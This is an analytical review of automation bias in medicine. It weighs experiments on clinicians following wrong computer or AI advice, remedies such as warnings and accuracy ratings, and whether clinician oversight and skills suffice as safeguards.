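In Southern and Arnsten's experiment, residents picked a handout from a concealed stack. It described a patient with chest pain, and on some copies the ECG included a computer report of an acute heart attack. According to *Article review* (2010), a blog post about the experiment, the right answer was that the ECG was not diagnostic and the patient needed minimal treatment. She had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart.

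The report did not significantly change how residents read the trace. Yet 30% of those who had it recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to reopen blocked arteries, compared with 10% of those without it. Southern and Arnsten concluded that researchers who examine only the readings will underestimate the harm.

Nearly all of the extra recommendations came from residents who had read the ECG as showing ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Among these residents, 54% recommended the procedure with the computer's report and 25% without it. By subtraction, only about two of the 28 residents who disagreed with the report recommended the procedure. The report seems to have made residents surer of a mistake they had already made, and rarely to have led them to act against their own reading. It is normally sensible to be surer when a second opinion agrees, though a single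 ECG can't show how general this pattern is.

### The same advice from a colleague

If clinicians are biased towards machines in particular, they should resist wrong advice better when it comes from a person. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this directly with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a diagnosis offered as advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the study labelled it as the output of an AI system in half of the design and as the opinion of an experienced radiologist in the other half. Each participant received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

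| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy from right to wrong advice | About 40 points | About 38 points |
| Effect of the AI label on accuracy | None detected | None detected |
| Effect of the AI label on ratings of the advice | Lower ratings | None detected |
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

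Wrong advice made the radiologists' diagnoses much worse, regardless of who they were told had given it. They thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI, but this did not show in their diagnoses. Asking doctors whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

The experiment is strong evidence against a large preference for machines, but it can't exclude a modest preference for or against them. Given the published standard errors, one label could have roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis, at least for one of the two kinds of advice. Some of the wrong answers would also have occurred without advice, but the experiment can't show how many because it had no group without advice.

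Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who got both misleading cases wrong as susceptible, but two cases are weak evidence about any one physician. Radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong. If they had all been equally easy to mislead, about a quarter would have been wrong twice and a quarter right twice by chance, which is close to what happened.

Other experiments suggest that people do expect more of machines, at least at first. In an experiment by Dzindolet, one of several outside medicine that Goddard reviewed, students predicted that an automated aid would outperform a human one. In a driving simulation by Ma, 20 students initially trusted an automated navigator more than a person giving directions by phone. Their trust fell as the advice got worse, with no significant difference between the two advisers. Madhavan's participants, who screened luggage,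 trusted an automated "novice" more than a human novice, but they trusted a human expert more than an automated one. People's beliefs about an adviser's competence seem to matter at least as much as whether the adviser is a machine.

The Qazi trial leaves open whether physicians are biased towards machines or are misled by bad information from any source, because none of its physicians received advice from a person. In their reply in *NEJM AI* (2026), Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the result shows the effect of inaccurate information, which also occurs when physicians consult other people. Gaube's experiment supports their argument. A physician may well do as badly after confident but wrong advice from a senior colleague as after wrong advice from ChatGPT.

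#### What remains of automation bias

Defenders of the term can reply that automation bias was originally defined as letting a machine's output take the place of looking for evidence, not as trusting machines more than people. People may do the same with a colleague's opinion, in which case automation bias would still be real, but as one case of a broader habit. This reply, however, doesn't support the claim that doctors find machines especially hard to resist.

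Researchers can measure how much people check a computer's advice, and bad information alone would give people no particular reason to check less. Hillson's physicians spent 15 seconds less on each ECG, or about a quarter less time, when it came with a report. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people who did less verification, such as looking up drug references, made more commission errors. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because careful people may both check more and make fewer errors for other reasons. Lyell and colleagues also mention people who opened the information they needed but failed to take it in.

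Software also differs from a colleague in how it gives advice. As Gaube and colleagues point out, doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves. The conversation also lets them both express doubt. A program may display its answer on every case before the doctor has looked, and may not show any uncertainty. Even if a single piece of wrong advice is equally persuasive from either source, the program can do more harm because it gives advice more often and leaves the doctor less chance to form an independent opinion.

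Omission errors are the hardest for the information account to explain. Alberdi's readers missed cancers on films where the software had marked nothing, so they had no false statement to believe. The missing mark could be called misleading information, but it can reassure a reader only if the software normally marks problems, and few doctors have a colleague who reviews every case and comments only when there is a problem. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly treats poor monitoring of highly reliable systems as separate from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

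### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Suppose a doctor is right in 60% of cases, a program is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor always follows the program, 36 wrong answers in every 100 cases become right and six right answers become wrong. All ten of the program's errors become the doctor's commission errors, but the patients are still much better off. A researcher who examined only those ten cases would see the doctor's accuracy fall from 60% to zero.

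The program's accuracy is far above this doctor's break-even accuracy, so deferring is a good policy. A doctor who can tell which cases to defer on will do better still. For a yes-or-no question, let c be the doctor's chance of being right on this particular case, judged from the evidence before seeing the advice, and let q be the program's accuracy on cases like it. If the two disagree and their errors are unrelated, then:

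Chance that the doctor is right = c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

When a doctor and a program disagree, the doctor is more likely to be right than wrong only if the doctor's initial chance of being right is higher than the program's. Suppose the program is right 90% of the time. A doctor with a 70% chance of being right should accept the program's answer, because the disagreement lowers that chance to 21%. A doctor with a 95% chance should keep their own answer, because the chance falls only to 68%. This rule works only if the doctor's confidence is accurate. Someone who feels 95% sure but is right in only 70% of such cases will keep too many wrong answers.

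*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* similarly suggests that physicians treat an AI's opinion like that of a colleague with slightly different expertise, weighing it by their own and the colleague's past performance and by how sure the colleague is about the current case.

Doctors can also look for more evidence before deciding. Whether they should depends on how long checking takes and what is at stake. If checking a recommendation takes 30 seconds, a doctor can check all 100 in 50 minutes and may catch most of the ten errors. If it takes half an hour, checking them all takes 50 hours. It may be reasonable to accept a suggested skin cream on the program's record alone, but not a suggested chemotherapy dose.

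A doctor shows bias by relying on the system more than its accuracy and the available evidence justify. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi's group, defines automation bias more broadly, as uncritical acceptance of automated output. But accepting output without scrutiny is sometimes the best use of a doctor's time. The trial's stated goal, for physicians to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendations, is closer to the narrower definition.

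Few clinical experiments meet this standard, mainly because participants could not know how accurate the system was. Dratsch's radiologists, for example, had some reason to trust the wrong suggestions, because the system's first ten suggestions had all been right. Some may still have ignored clear signs on the mammogram, but nobody can say how often.

Skitka's flight experiment is a much clearer test because the students knew that the gauges were more reliable than the aid. In a clinical version, researchers would tell doctors the system's real accuracy, record their confidence before showing them the advice, and give them a reliable source to check the advice against.

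### Rejecting good advice

A doctor can also rely on a system less than the evidence justifies. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for distrust of advice because it comes from a machine. If the doctor in the example ignored the program, he or she would keep the six right answers but lose the 36 corrections. The more accurate the program, the more corrections the doctor would lose for each right answer kept.

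People can reject good advice even when they have no other information. In a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann, which Goddard describes, 50 students diagnosed simulated pump failures using only the advice of an aid that was right 80% of the time. The best policy was to agree every time, but only four students did. Half disagreed with the aid before it had made a mistake. Those who agreed on nearly all trials got 78% of the diagnoses correct. The others gradually settled on agreeing about as often as the aid was right, and got fewer diagnoses correct. The students who nearly always agreed made commission errors by following the best strategy available. By the stricter definitions they showed no bias, because they had no contrary evidence to neglect.

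Doctors usually have more information than this, which makes it harder to judge whether they are right to reject advice. Dreiseitl found that 52 dermatologists changed a yes-or-no decision on a program's recommendation in only 24% of cases, and were less willing to do so when they were confident. The analysis did not cover whether the recommendations were right, so keeping their original decisions in the other 76% of cases could reflect stubbornness or good judgement.

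A program can also go unused because it has little to offer. Unlike participants in most before-and-after experiments, Berner's residents gained nothing overall from the diagnostic program, correcting 20 diagnoses and losing 21 correct ones. They seemed willing to take correct advice when they saw it. In the eight cases where a resident was wrong and the program listed the right diagnosis among its first ten, the resident added it seven times. The residents left 83% of their wrong diagnoses uncorrected, but the program had usually not put the right diagnosis where they would see it.

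Refusing a machine's advice does not prove an aversion to machines either. Earlier research cited by Gaube and colleagues suggests that people often give other people's advice too little weight compared with their own opinion. The radiologists in their study rated AI advice lower but followed it as much as advice attributed to a colleague. The clinical officers in Kenya who disregarded valid alerts may likewise have been busy or confident in their own plan, rather than averse to computers.

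*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, observes that researchers seldom analyse excessive trust and excessive distrust together. When clinicians reject advice and patients suffer, researchers look for ways to increase trust. When clinicians accept bad advice, researchers look for faults in the algorithm. Yet the same clinician can make both mistakes in one session, as Goddard's GPs did. Making these GPs more suspicious would have protected some right prescriptions but prevented more corrections of wrong ones.

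*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a Japanese experiment with 20 physicians, assessed both mistakes at once by checking whether physicians trusted the AI correctly in each case. Ten of the physicians judged whether to trust the AI, and they were correct in 123 of 200 cases (61.5%). They got 54.5% of the diagnoses right in those cases and 20.8% in the rest. A physician who recognises the right diagnosis will also recognise that the AI has found it, so this gap does not prove that better judgement of the AI led to better diagnoses. These ten physicians were no more accurate overall than the ten who did not make the judgement (41.5% against 46%).

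## Why clinicians accept wrong advice, and what reduces it

A clinician can catch wrong advice by already knowing the right answer or by verifying the advice. Both take effort, which seems unnecessary when the advice is usually right. Most experiments record only whether clinicians' final decisions were right. One experiment on electronic prescribing also recorded what participants checked, so it shows more about how the errors happened.

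### What students checked before prescribing

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients. Each list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, decision support software warned against the dangerous medicine. For another three, the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. For the remaining three, the students knew they had no decision support.

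The students could open a standard drug reference from the order screen, and it had enough information to identify every dangerous medicine. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed. Students who made errors by following the software therefore had access to better evidence, as did the participants in Skitka's flight experiment.

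Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera used the software's log to see which entries the students had opened (*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, 2019). The last three rows of the table come from this later analysis, which excluded the scenarios with an interruption.

| | No support | Correct support | Wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
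| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Opened the entry for the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Missed the danger after opening the entry | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the danger without opening the entry | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

Compared with working without the software, students were 41 percentage points less likely to miss a dangerous medicine when the software flagged it, and 29 points more likely to miss one when the software failed to flag it. If students always reacted this way, the software would have to overlook about 59% of dangerous medicines before students missed more with it than without it. This estimate doesn't account for false alerts, which led students to withhold many medicines that patients needed.

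When the software failed to warn about a dangerous medicine, students missed it more often, partly because fewer of them looked it up. Only 15% opened the medicine's entry, compared with 47% when they had no support. If students with wrong support had opened the entry as often as those without support, and if opening it had helped them as much as it seems to have helped the few who did, they would have missed about 65% of the dangerous medicines in these scenarios instead of 77%. Without support, students missed 47%. Fewer look-ups therefore explain about two-fifths of the extra misses, and perhaps less, because students who opened the entry may already have suspected something.

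The students also seem to have made less use of what they knew. When they had no support, they caught 54 of 240 dangerous medicines without opening the entry. With wrong support, they caught only 35 of 240 this way, even though they skipped the entry far more often. Some must have missed dangers that they would have recognised without support.

Students who opened any reference spent 34% of their time reading references when they had no support, 27% when the support was wrong and 18% when it was correct. The researchers chose which scenarios had support, so support caused this drop in checking. Less checking was only correlated with more errors, though Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera consider it very likely that less checking caused them. That is plausible when the reference contains the answer.

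#### Looking at the answer and missing it

Many students made the wrong decision even after opening the right entry. Of those who looked up a medicine after a false alert, 46% still withheld it, although the entry contradicted the alert. When the software had missed a danger, 46% of those who opened the medicine's entry still prescribed it.

Researchers call this "looking but not seeing", and one explanation is that people who trust a system think less about the information they use to check it. The second figure is weak evidence for that explanation, because it comes from only 37 cases and 35% of students without support also read the entry and missed the danger. Much of the failure may be ordinary misreading by students with little prescribing experience.

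A 2018 analysis of the same experiment found no evidence that overload caused the students' errors. Students who made omission errors, missing the dangerous medicine, had a lower mental load than those who caught it, probably because they made little effort. Mental load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not. Neither interruptions nor a longer list of medicines made students more likely to make errors by relying on the software. The experiment shows that people can rely too much on software even when they have plenty of time. It does not contradict the view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that competing tasks cause complacency, because the students had no deadline and no other patients.

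### How hard the advice is to check

Researchers in aviation and process control had generally thought that automation bias occurs only when people handle several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera tested this view in a review of 40 studies, six of them from healthcare. They rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how much information a person has to find, hold in mind and combine to check whether the automation is right. A pilot can easily compare a warning with one gauge, but a doctor confirming that eight medicines are safe together has to consider each one against the others and against the patient's conditions, allergies and test results.

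The review found automation bias in single tasks too, typically where people were diagnosing rather than monitoring and the advice was hard to verify. This would help explain why clinicians are vulnerable even in a quiet room with one written case. The effect of multitasking is consistent with this explanation, because each additional system adds to the work of checking.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a later review of medical education, states as a general rule that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to corroborate. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the studies Lyell and Coiera compared also differed in many other ways.

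The prescribing experiment varied complexity directly and did not confirm the rule. Students spent a smaller share of their time on references when they had eight medicines to prescribe instead of three (20% against 34%), but they did not make more automation errors. Even the short lists may have been hard enough to discourage checking, since students without support missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines on both short and long lists. A test that included a very easy version of the task would be more informative.

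### Better judgement or less trust

A remedy can reduce harm from wrong advice by improving discrimination, so that clinicians accept right advice more readily than wrong advice, or by making them distrust all advice. Clinicians follow fewer wrong suggestions in both cases, so researchers who count only those suggestions cannot distinguish the two effects.

Goddard's GPs prescribed correctly 7.9 percentage points more often after seeing advice that was right 70% of the time. If a warning had halved their acceptance of all advice, they would have lost half as many right prescriptions but also corrected half as many wrong ones, and the gain would have shrunk to about four points. If the warning had halved only their acceptance of wrong advice, the gain would have grown to about 10.5 points. General distrust improves accuracy only when the advice causes more errors than it corrects, in which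 case it might be better to switch the software off.

### Training

In their 2011 review, Goddard and colleagues listed training and making users feel accountable for their decisions among the measures that can reduce automation bias. Lyell and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2017, writing that attempts to counter the bias had had little success. Those attempts included teaching people about the bias, letting them experience failures of the automation, and prompting them to verify its output.

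For example, 11 of their 120 students never opened the reference in the scenarios analysed, even though they had all watched a video on how to look up a medicine and the researchers had told them to do it every time. Physicians in Qazi's trials were also still affected by planted errors after a 20-hour course, though the course may have helped.

The content of the training is likely to matter. Teaching doctors that software makes mistakes does not show them which recommendations are wrong, so it can only encourage checking or lower trust. Training in pharmacology gives them an independent basis for judging a particular prescription. Practice with feedback on a system's answers could also help them distinguish correct from incorrect advice if the system tends to fail on recognisable types of case.

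### Warnings about error

Warnings are much easier to provide than training. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants judged whether a tissue sample came from a sick patient, based on the proportion of dark and light cells in a picture. They classified 60 samples with suggestions from an AI that repeatedly made the same type of mistake, and then 25 more on their own.

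In the first experiment, 64 participants were told that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, 52 were told that 80% were correct, and 59 were told nothing about its accuracy. Stressing the errors reduced the tendency to follow wrong suggestions more than stressing the accuracy did. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped, and participants who saw it were less likely to repeat the AI's characteristic mistake later, when they worked alone. This matters because someone who has picked up a system's errors can no longer check it independently.

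The third experiment added 78 people who saw the warning but had no AI. Warned participants with AI still made more errors than this group, as the break-even calculation would predict for an easy task. In an earlier study, people had done well without help on a similar task.

The first experiment suggests that warnings work at least partly by making people more cautious in general. "20% wrong" and "80% correct" give the same information, so participants who saw the first version knew no more about which suggestions to reject. Vicente and Matute cite Kim and Song, who found that people given any information about an AI's accuracy trusted it less and accepted fewer of its recommendations, however the researchers phrased it. But caution may also make people look harder at the picture, and in this task a careful look was usually enough to find the answer. Caution may help less when a doctor can't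 easily verify a diagnosis.

*Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring, tested whether warnings make people check more carefully. Participants chose between job applicants with help from software. Those warned that the software could make errors averaged 22 clicks on one set of detailed pages, compared with 12 in the control group and 15 among people reminded that they were responsible for the decision. However, the warned group spent about half as long as the control group on the main pages at that level, and individuals varied widely. People who checked more chose more suitable applicants. The warning seems to have changed where people looked more than it changed how long they looked, and the reminder of responsibility changed little.

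### A rating for each recommendation

Unlike a general warning, a rating can vary with the recommendation. Qazi's group tested such a rating in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each had six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

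Half of the physicians in the trial were a control group who saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic idea of how far to trust it. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number with a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average judgement of three other language models, each from a different family.

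Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference to the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. That would be a large benefit from something that takes a few seconds to read, though the interval also includes a very small benefit.

The average does not show that the physicians became better at telling good advice from bad. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a physician who is right more than half the time alone could have scored higher by ignoring some of the advice at random. Separate results for the sound and flawed recommendations would show whether the physicians got better at telling them apart. The physicians also saw the two cues together, although the cues should work differently. Only the red and green lights can help a physician choose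 between two recommendations, because ChatGPT's overall accuracy is the same for both.

The rating therefore seems more likely than a general warning to help physicians tell right advice from wrong. Unlike the heatmaps that did little for Jabbour's clinicians, it also adds a judgement from outside the model. How well this works in practice depends on whether the other models make different mistakes from ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the errors in this trial, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. But models trained on similar text may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, and the physician would then see a green light beside wrong advice.

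A rating also moves part of the checking from the physician to other software. That may be a good use of the software, but physicians could do even less of the checking themselves if the ratings are usually right.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice, so that it can't shape their first impression. Everett and colleagues tested this in a trial with 70 American physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Of these, 27 could see the AI's analysis from the start, while the other 43 first wrote down their own answers using ordinary references. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, could also show where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

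| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Gain over physicians' unaided answers (75%) | 9.9 points | 6.8 points |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Physicians who saw the AI first scored three points higher in total than those who committed to an answer first, but the difference could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps, they did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16). Committing to an answer first therefore showed no benefit and may have worsened physicians' final decisions.

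Among physicians who gave an answer before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% once they had seen it. All but one of the decreases were a single point on a four-point scale. As in other before-and-after comparisons, some of the changes may have come from physicians reconsidering the case.

Forming a view first could still protect against wrong advice despite these results, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored close to 90%. When the AI is that accurate, physicians who defend their first answers against its advice will mostly be defending worse ones. Committing to an answer first probably makes physicians less likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, which lowers their accuracy when the AI is strong and preserves some of it when the AI is weak. To find out whether it also helps them tell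 right advice from wrong, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with some of the advice deliberately wrong.

In the same trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to disregard these answers, but its supposedly independent analysis tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A physician may take such agreement as confirmation, even though it arises partly because the AI has seen the physician's answer. Designers can avoid this by running the AI's analysis before the system receives the physician's answer and showing it only after the physician has answered.

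### The time that checking takes

Answering first added 57 seconds per case in Everett's trial, which was not statistically significant. The increase was 92 seconds, or about 15%, when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure. An extra 92 seconds per case would add 46 minutes a day at a clinic that sees 30 patients daily, if its cases resembled those in the trial.

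Full verification takes more time. Students in the prescribing experiment typically took 2 minutes 45 seconds to prescribe three medicines. If looking up each medicine properly took a minute, the look-ups alone would take three minutes. A doctor who did this for every order would be doing the whole safety check by hand, so the software would save no time and would help only by catching what the doctor overlooked.

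Checking can also catch very few errors. Suppose that one prescription in 200 is dangerous and draws no alert. Students whose decision support was wrong caught 54% of such dangers when they opened the entry and 17% when they did not. If opening the entry caused the whole difference, a doctor who looked up everything would catch one extra danger for about every 540 look-ups, or nine hours of reading at a minute each. This might be worthwhile for drugs that can kill, but hardly for every order on a busy ward. As software improves, each check becomes even less likely to find an error. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more heavily on highly accurate automation, so they are less prepared for the errors that remain.

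Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera accept that checking every prescription is impractical and undesirable. They advise clinicians to verify when a medicine or condition is unfamiliar, or when they suspect a problem even without an alert. The advice is sensible, but it depends on clinicians knowing when to be suspicious. The GPs in Goddard's study were as confident after a harmful change as after a helpful one, so a doctor's doubt may not be a reliable prompt to check.

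Selective checking also works better against false alerts than against missing ones, since a doctor who sees an alert at least knows which medicine to look up. In the prescribing experiment, students opened the entry for a medicine in 49% of cases where the software had wrongly warned against it, but in only 15% of cases where it had missed a real danger.

Designers could make checking quicker and simpler by putting the relevant information next to the order, without asking clinicians to be more suspicious. This should help clinicians tell correct alerts from false ones, because the same line of text can confirm a correct alert and expose a false one. Making the advice itself less prominent is a weaker measure, because it probably loses good suggestions along with bad ones. The residents in Berner's study were more likely to benefit from a correct diagnosis when it was near the top of the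 program's list. If the software fails to detect that a medicine is dangerous for a patient, it cannot pick out the line that explains why, and the doctor has to find that line in the full entry.

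## Whether a clinician in the loop is a sufficient safeguard

Hospitals and regulators often accept an imperfect system because a clinician makes the final decision. As an argument for safety, this rests on five premises:

1. The clinician has information that the system lacks.
2. The clinician could judge the case without the system.
3. The clinician has time to check the advice.
4. The clinician is free to disagree with it.
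5. The clinician disagrees mainly when the system is wrong.

Oversight can help even if these premises hold only some of the time. A doctor who catches half of a system's errors makes it safer, unless the doctor adds as many new ones. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to make an unsafe system safe needs all five premises to hold nearly all the time.

### Information about the patient and about the system

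A clinician can examine the patient, ask questions, learn from a relative what has changed since yesterday, and draw on background knowledge. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes an algorithm that predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous has a good reason to ignore that rating.

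Experiments with written cases hardly test this premise, because the clinician and the software usually work from the same text.

Clinicians know much less about how the system performs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor may well notice the false alarms, but missed cases are harder to notice because no alert appears and no single doctor sees enough of them to work out a rate.

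The same review describes a program that chose patients for extra care by estimating their needs from past spending. Hospitals and clinics had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program chose too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have found this fault, because each score could look reasonable on its own.

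### Unaided skill, and whether AI erodes it

Some clinicians cannot judge the case well enough on their own to catch the computer's errors. In Hillson's ECG experiment, physicians who had no computer report made two of the computer's three mistakes most of the time. If these physicians had checked the computer's reports, they would have removed few of those errors.

Regular use of AI might also weaken skills that clinicians already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel) during a colonoscopy, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without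 it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients whose colonoscopies were done without AI. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain it.

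However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, and busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

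The results with AI switched on also suggest that something other than loss of skill was involved. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance. If it was real, loss of skill could explain it only by outweighing all the help the AI gave, so a change in patients or workload is a more likely cause of at least part of the difference.

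A few endoscopists may also account for much of the result. Detection fell by 15 points among the five women and by three among the 14 men. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

Two other studies found no loss of skill:

| | Budzyń and colleagues | *Long-term impact* | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four Polish centres | One Japanese centre | Three Norwegian clinics |
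| When doctors worked without AI | On days when it was off | In rooms that did not have it | After the clinics had removed it |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 | 4,712 | 5,013 |
| Detection without AI | Fell | Did not fall | No clear change |

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is the closer comparison with the Polish study, because colonoscopies with and without AI continued side by side. But the study ran for three years, long enough that ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

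Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds of finding one were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval excludes the 31% reduction in odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated, though the two studies counted different growths.

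The Norwegian trial measured endoscopists' performance after the AI had been withdrawn, whereas the Polish study measured performance while endoscopists were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Withdrawing the AI may also have had little effect on their experienced endoscopists because it had made no clear difference to their performance even when it was on.

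Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, supported by one weak study. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. This becomes unsafe if the hospital does not preserve the skills that staff need when the tool fails. The distinction makes little difference for oversight, because the clinician has to catch errors in the part of the task that the tool has taken over.

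### Time and freedom to disagree

Careful checking can use up the time a system saves, as the prescribing experiment showed. Pressure to agree with the system can be just as practical a problem. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. Under the department's guideline, she is supposed to use an AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% probability of one condition, 13% of another and 11% of all the rest combined. The most likely condition fits what she has seen, so she starts treating it. But the patient has one of the rarer conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous.

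Nobody forbade the clinician to disagree with the system, but she was short of time, had been told to consult it, and thought it knew more than she did. Holm and colleagues compare overruling the system to overruling a senior colleague who has given advice over the phone.

The system in this example may have been working correctly. Even if its probabilities are accurate, about one in four patients with the same output has a condition other than the most likely diagnosis. To protect those patients, the doctor has to consider what the treatment would do to someone who does not have that diagnosis, which a list ranked by probability does not show.

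The example is invented, so it cannot show how common such pressure is. Some clinicians clearly do feel free to disagree. The officers in the Kenyan trial seldom followed serious alerts in full, but most of those alerts were sound, so the officers were often wrong to depart from them.

### Wrong ECG readings in ordinary care

Experiments can test the premises one at a time, but hospitals also need to know how many errors get through in practice. For *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. They found that 442 of the labels (19%) were wrong, and then examined the medical records of the 382 patients affected.

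| What happened | Patients | Share of the 382 with a wrong reading | Share of all 1,085 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician did not correct the reading | 92 | 24% | 8.5% |
| The patient had unnecessary tests | 90 | 24% | 8.3% |
| The patient received inappropriate treatment | 39 | 10% | 3.6% |
| The final diagnosis was intermittent atrial fibrillation | 43 | 11% | 4.0% |

The treatments included drugs to control the heart's rhythm and anti-clotting drugs, which can cause serious bleeding. The final diagnosis can also do harm for years, because later doctors may continue treatment because of it.

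The 24% measures how well oversight worked, because an uncorrected reading leads to the same needless treatment whether the physician deferred to the computer or made the mistake alone. It does not measure automation bias, since some of these physicians would have misread the ECG without the computer.

In other studies, the share of errors that physicians caught varied. *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* examined 217 wrong computer readings, including 119 in which the computer had missed atrial fibrillation. Only 17 (7.8%) went uncorrected, but the researchers also counted errors as corrected when a repeat computer reading had put them right. In *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm*, Smith, Rapin and colleagues (2019) found that when the conventional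 program was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the physicians who reviewed its output gave the right answer only 62% of the time.

### The errors that remain

The share of cases in which a machine's error survives checking is:

Remaining error = machine error rate × share of errors not caught

In Bogun's study, 35% of patients had at least one wrong computer reading, and physicians failed to correct the error for 24% of those patients. This left 8.5% of all patients in the study with an uncorrected error. This rate is high because every patient in the study had a computer reading of atrial fibrillation, and many such readings are false alarms. The computer is wrong less often across ECGs in general. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that its physicians had to revise 7.8% of computer statements about heart rhythm, excluding patients with pacemakers. If physicians missed 24% of such errors, about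 19 in every 1,000 ECGs would be left with a wrong rhythm statement.

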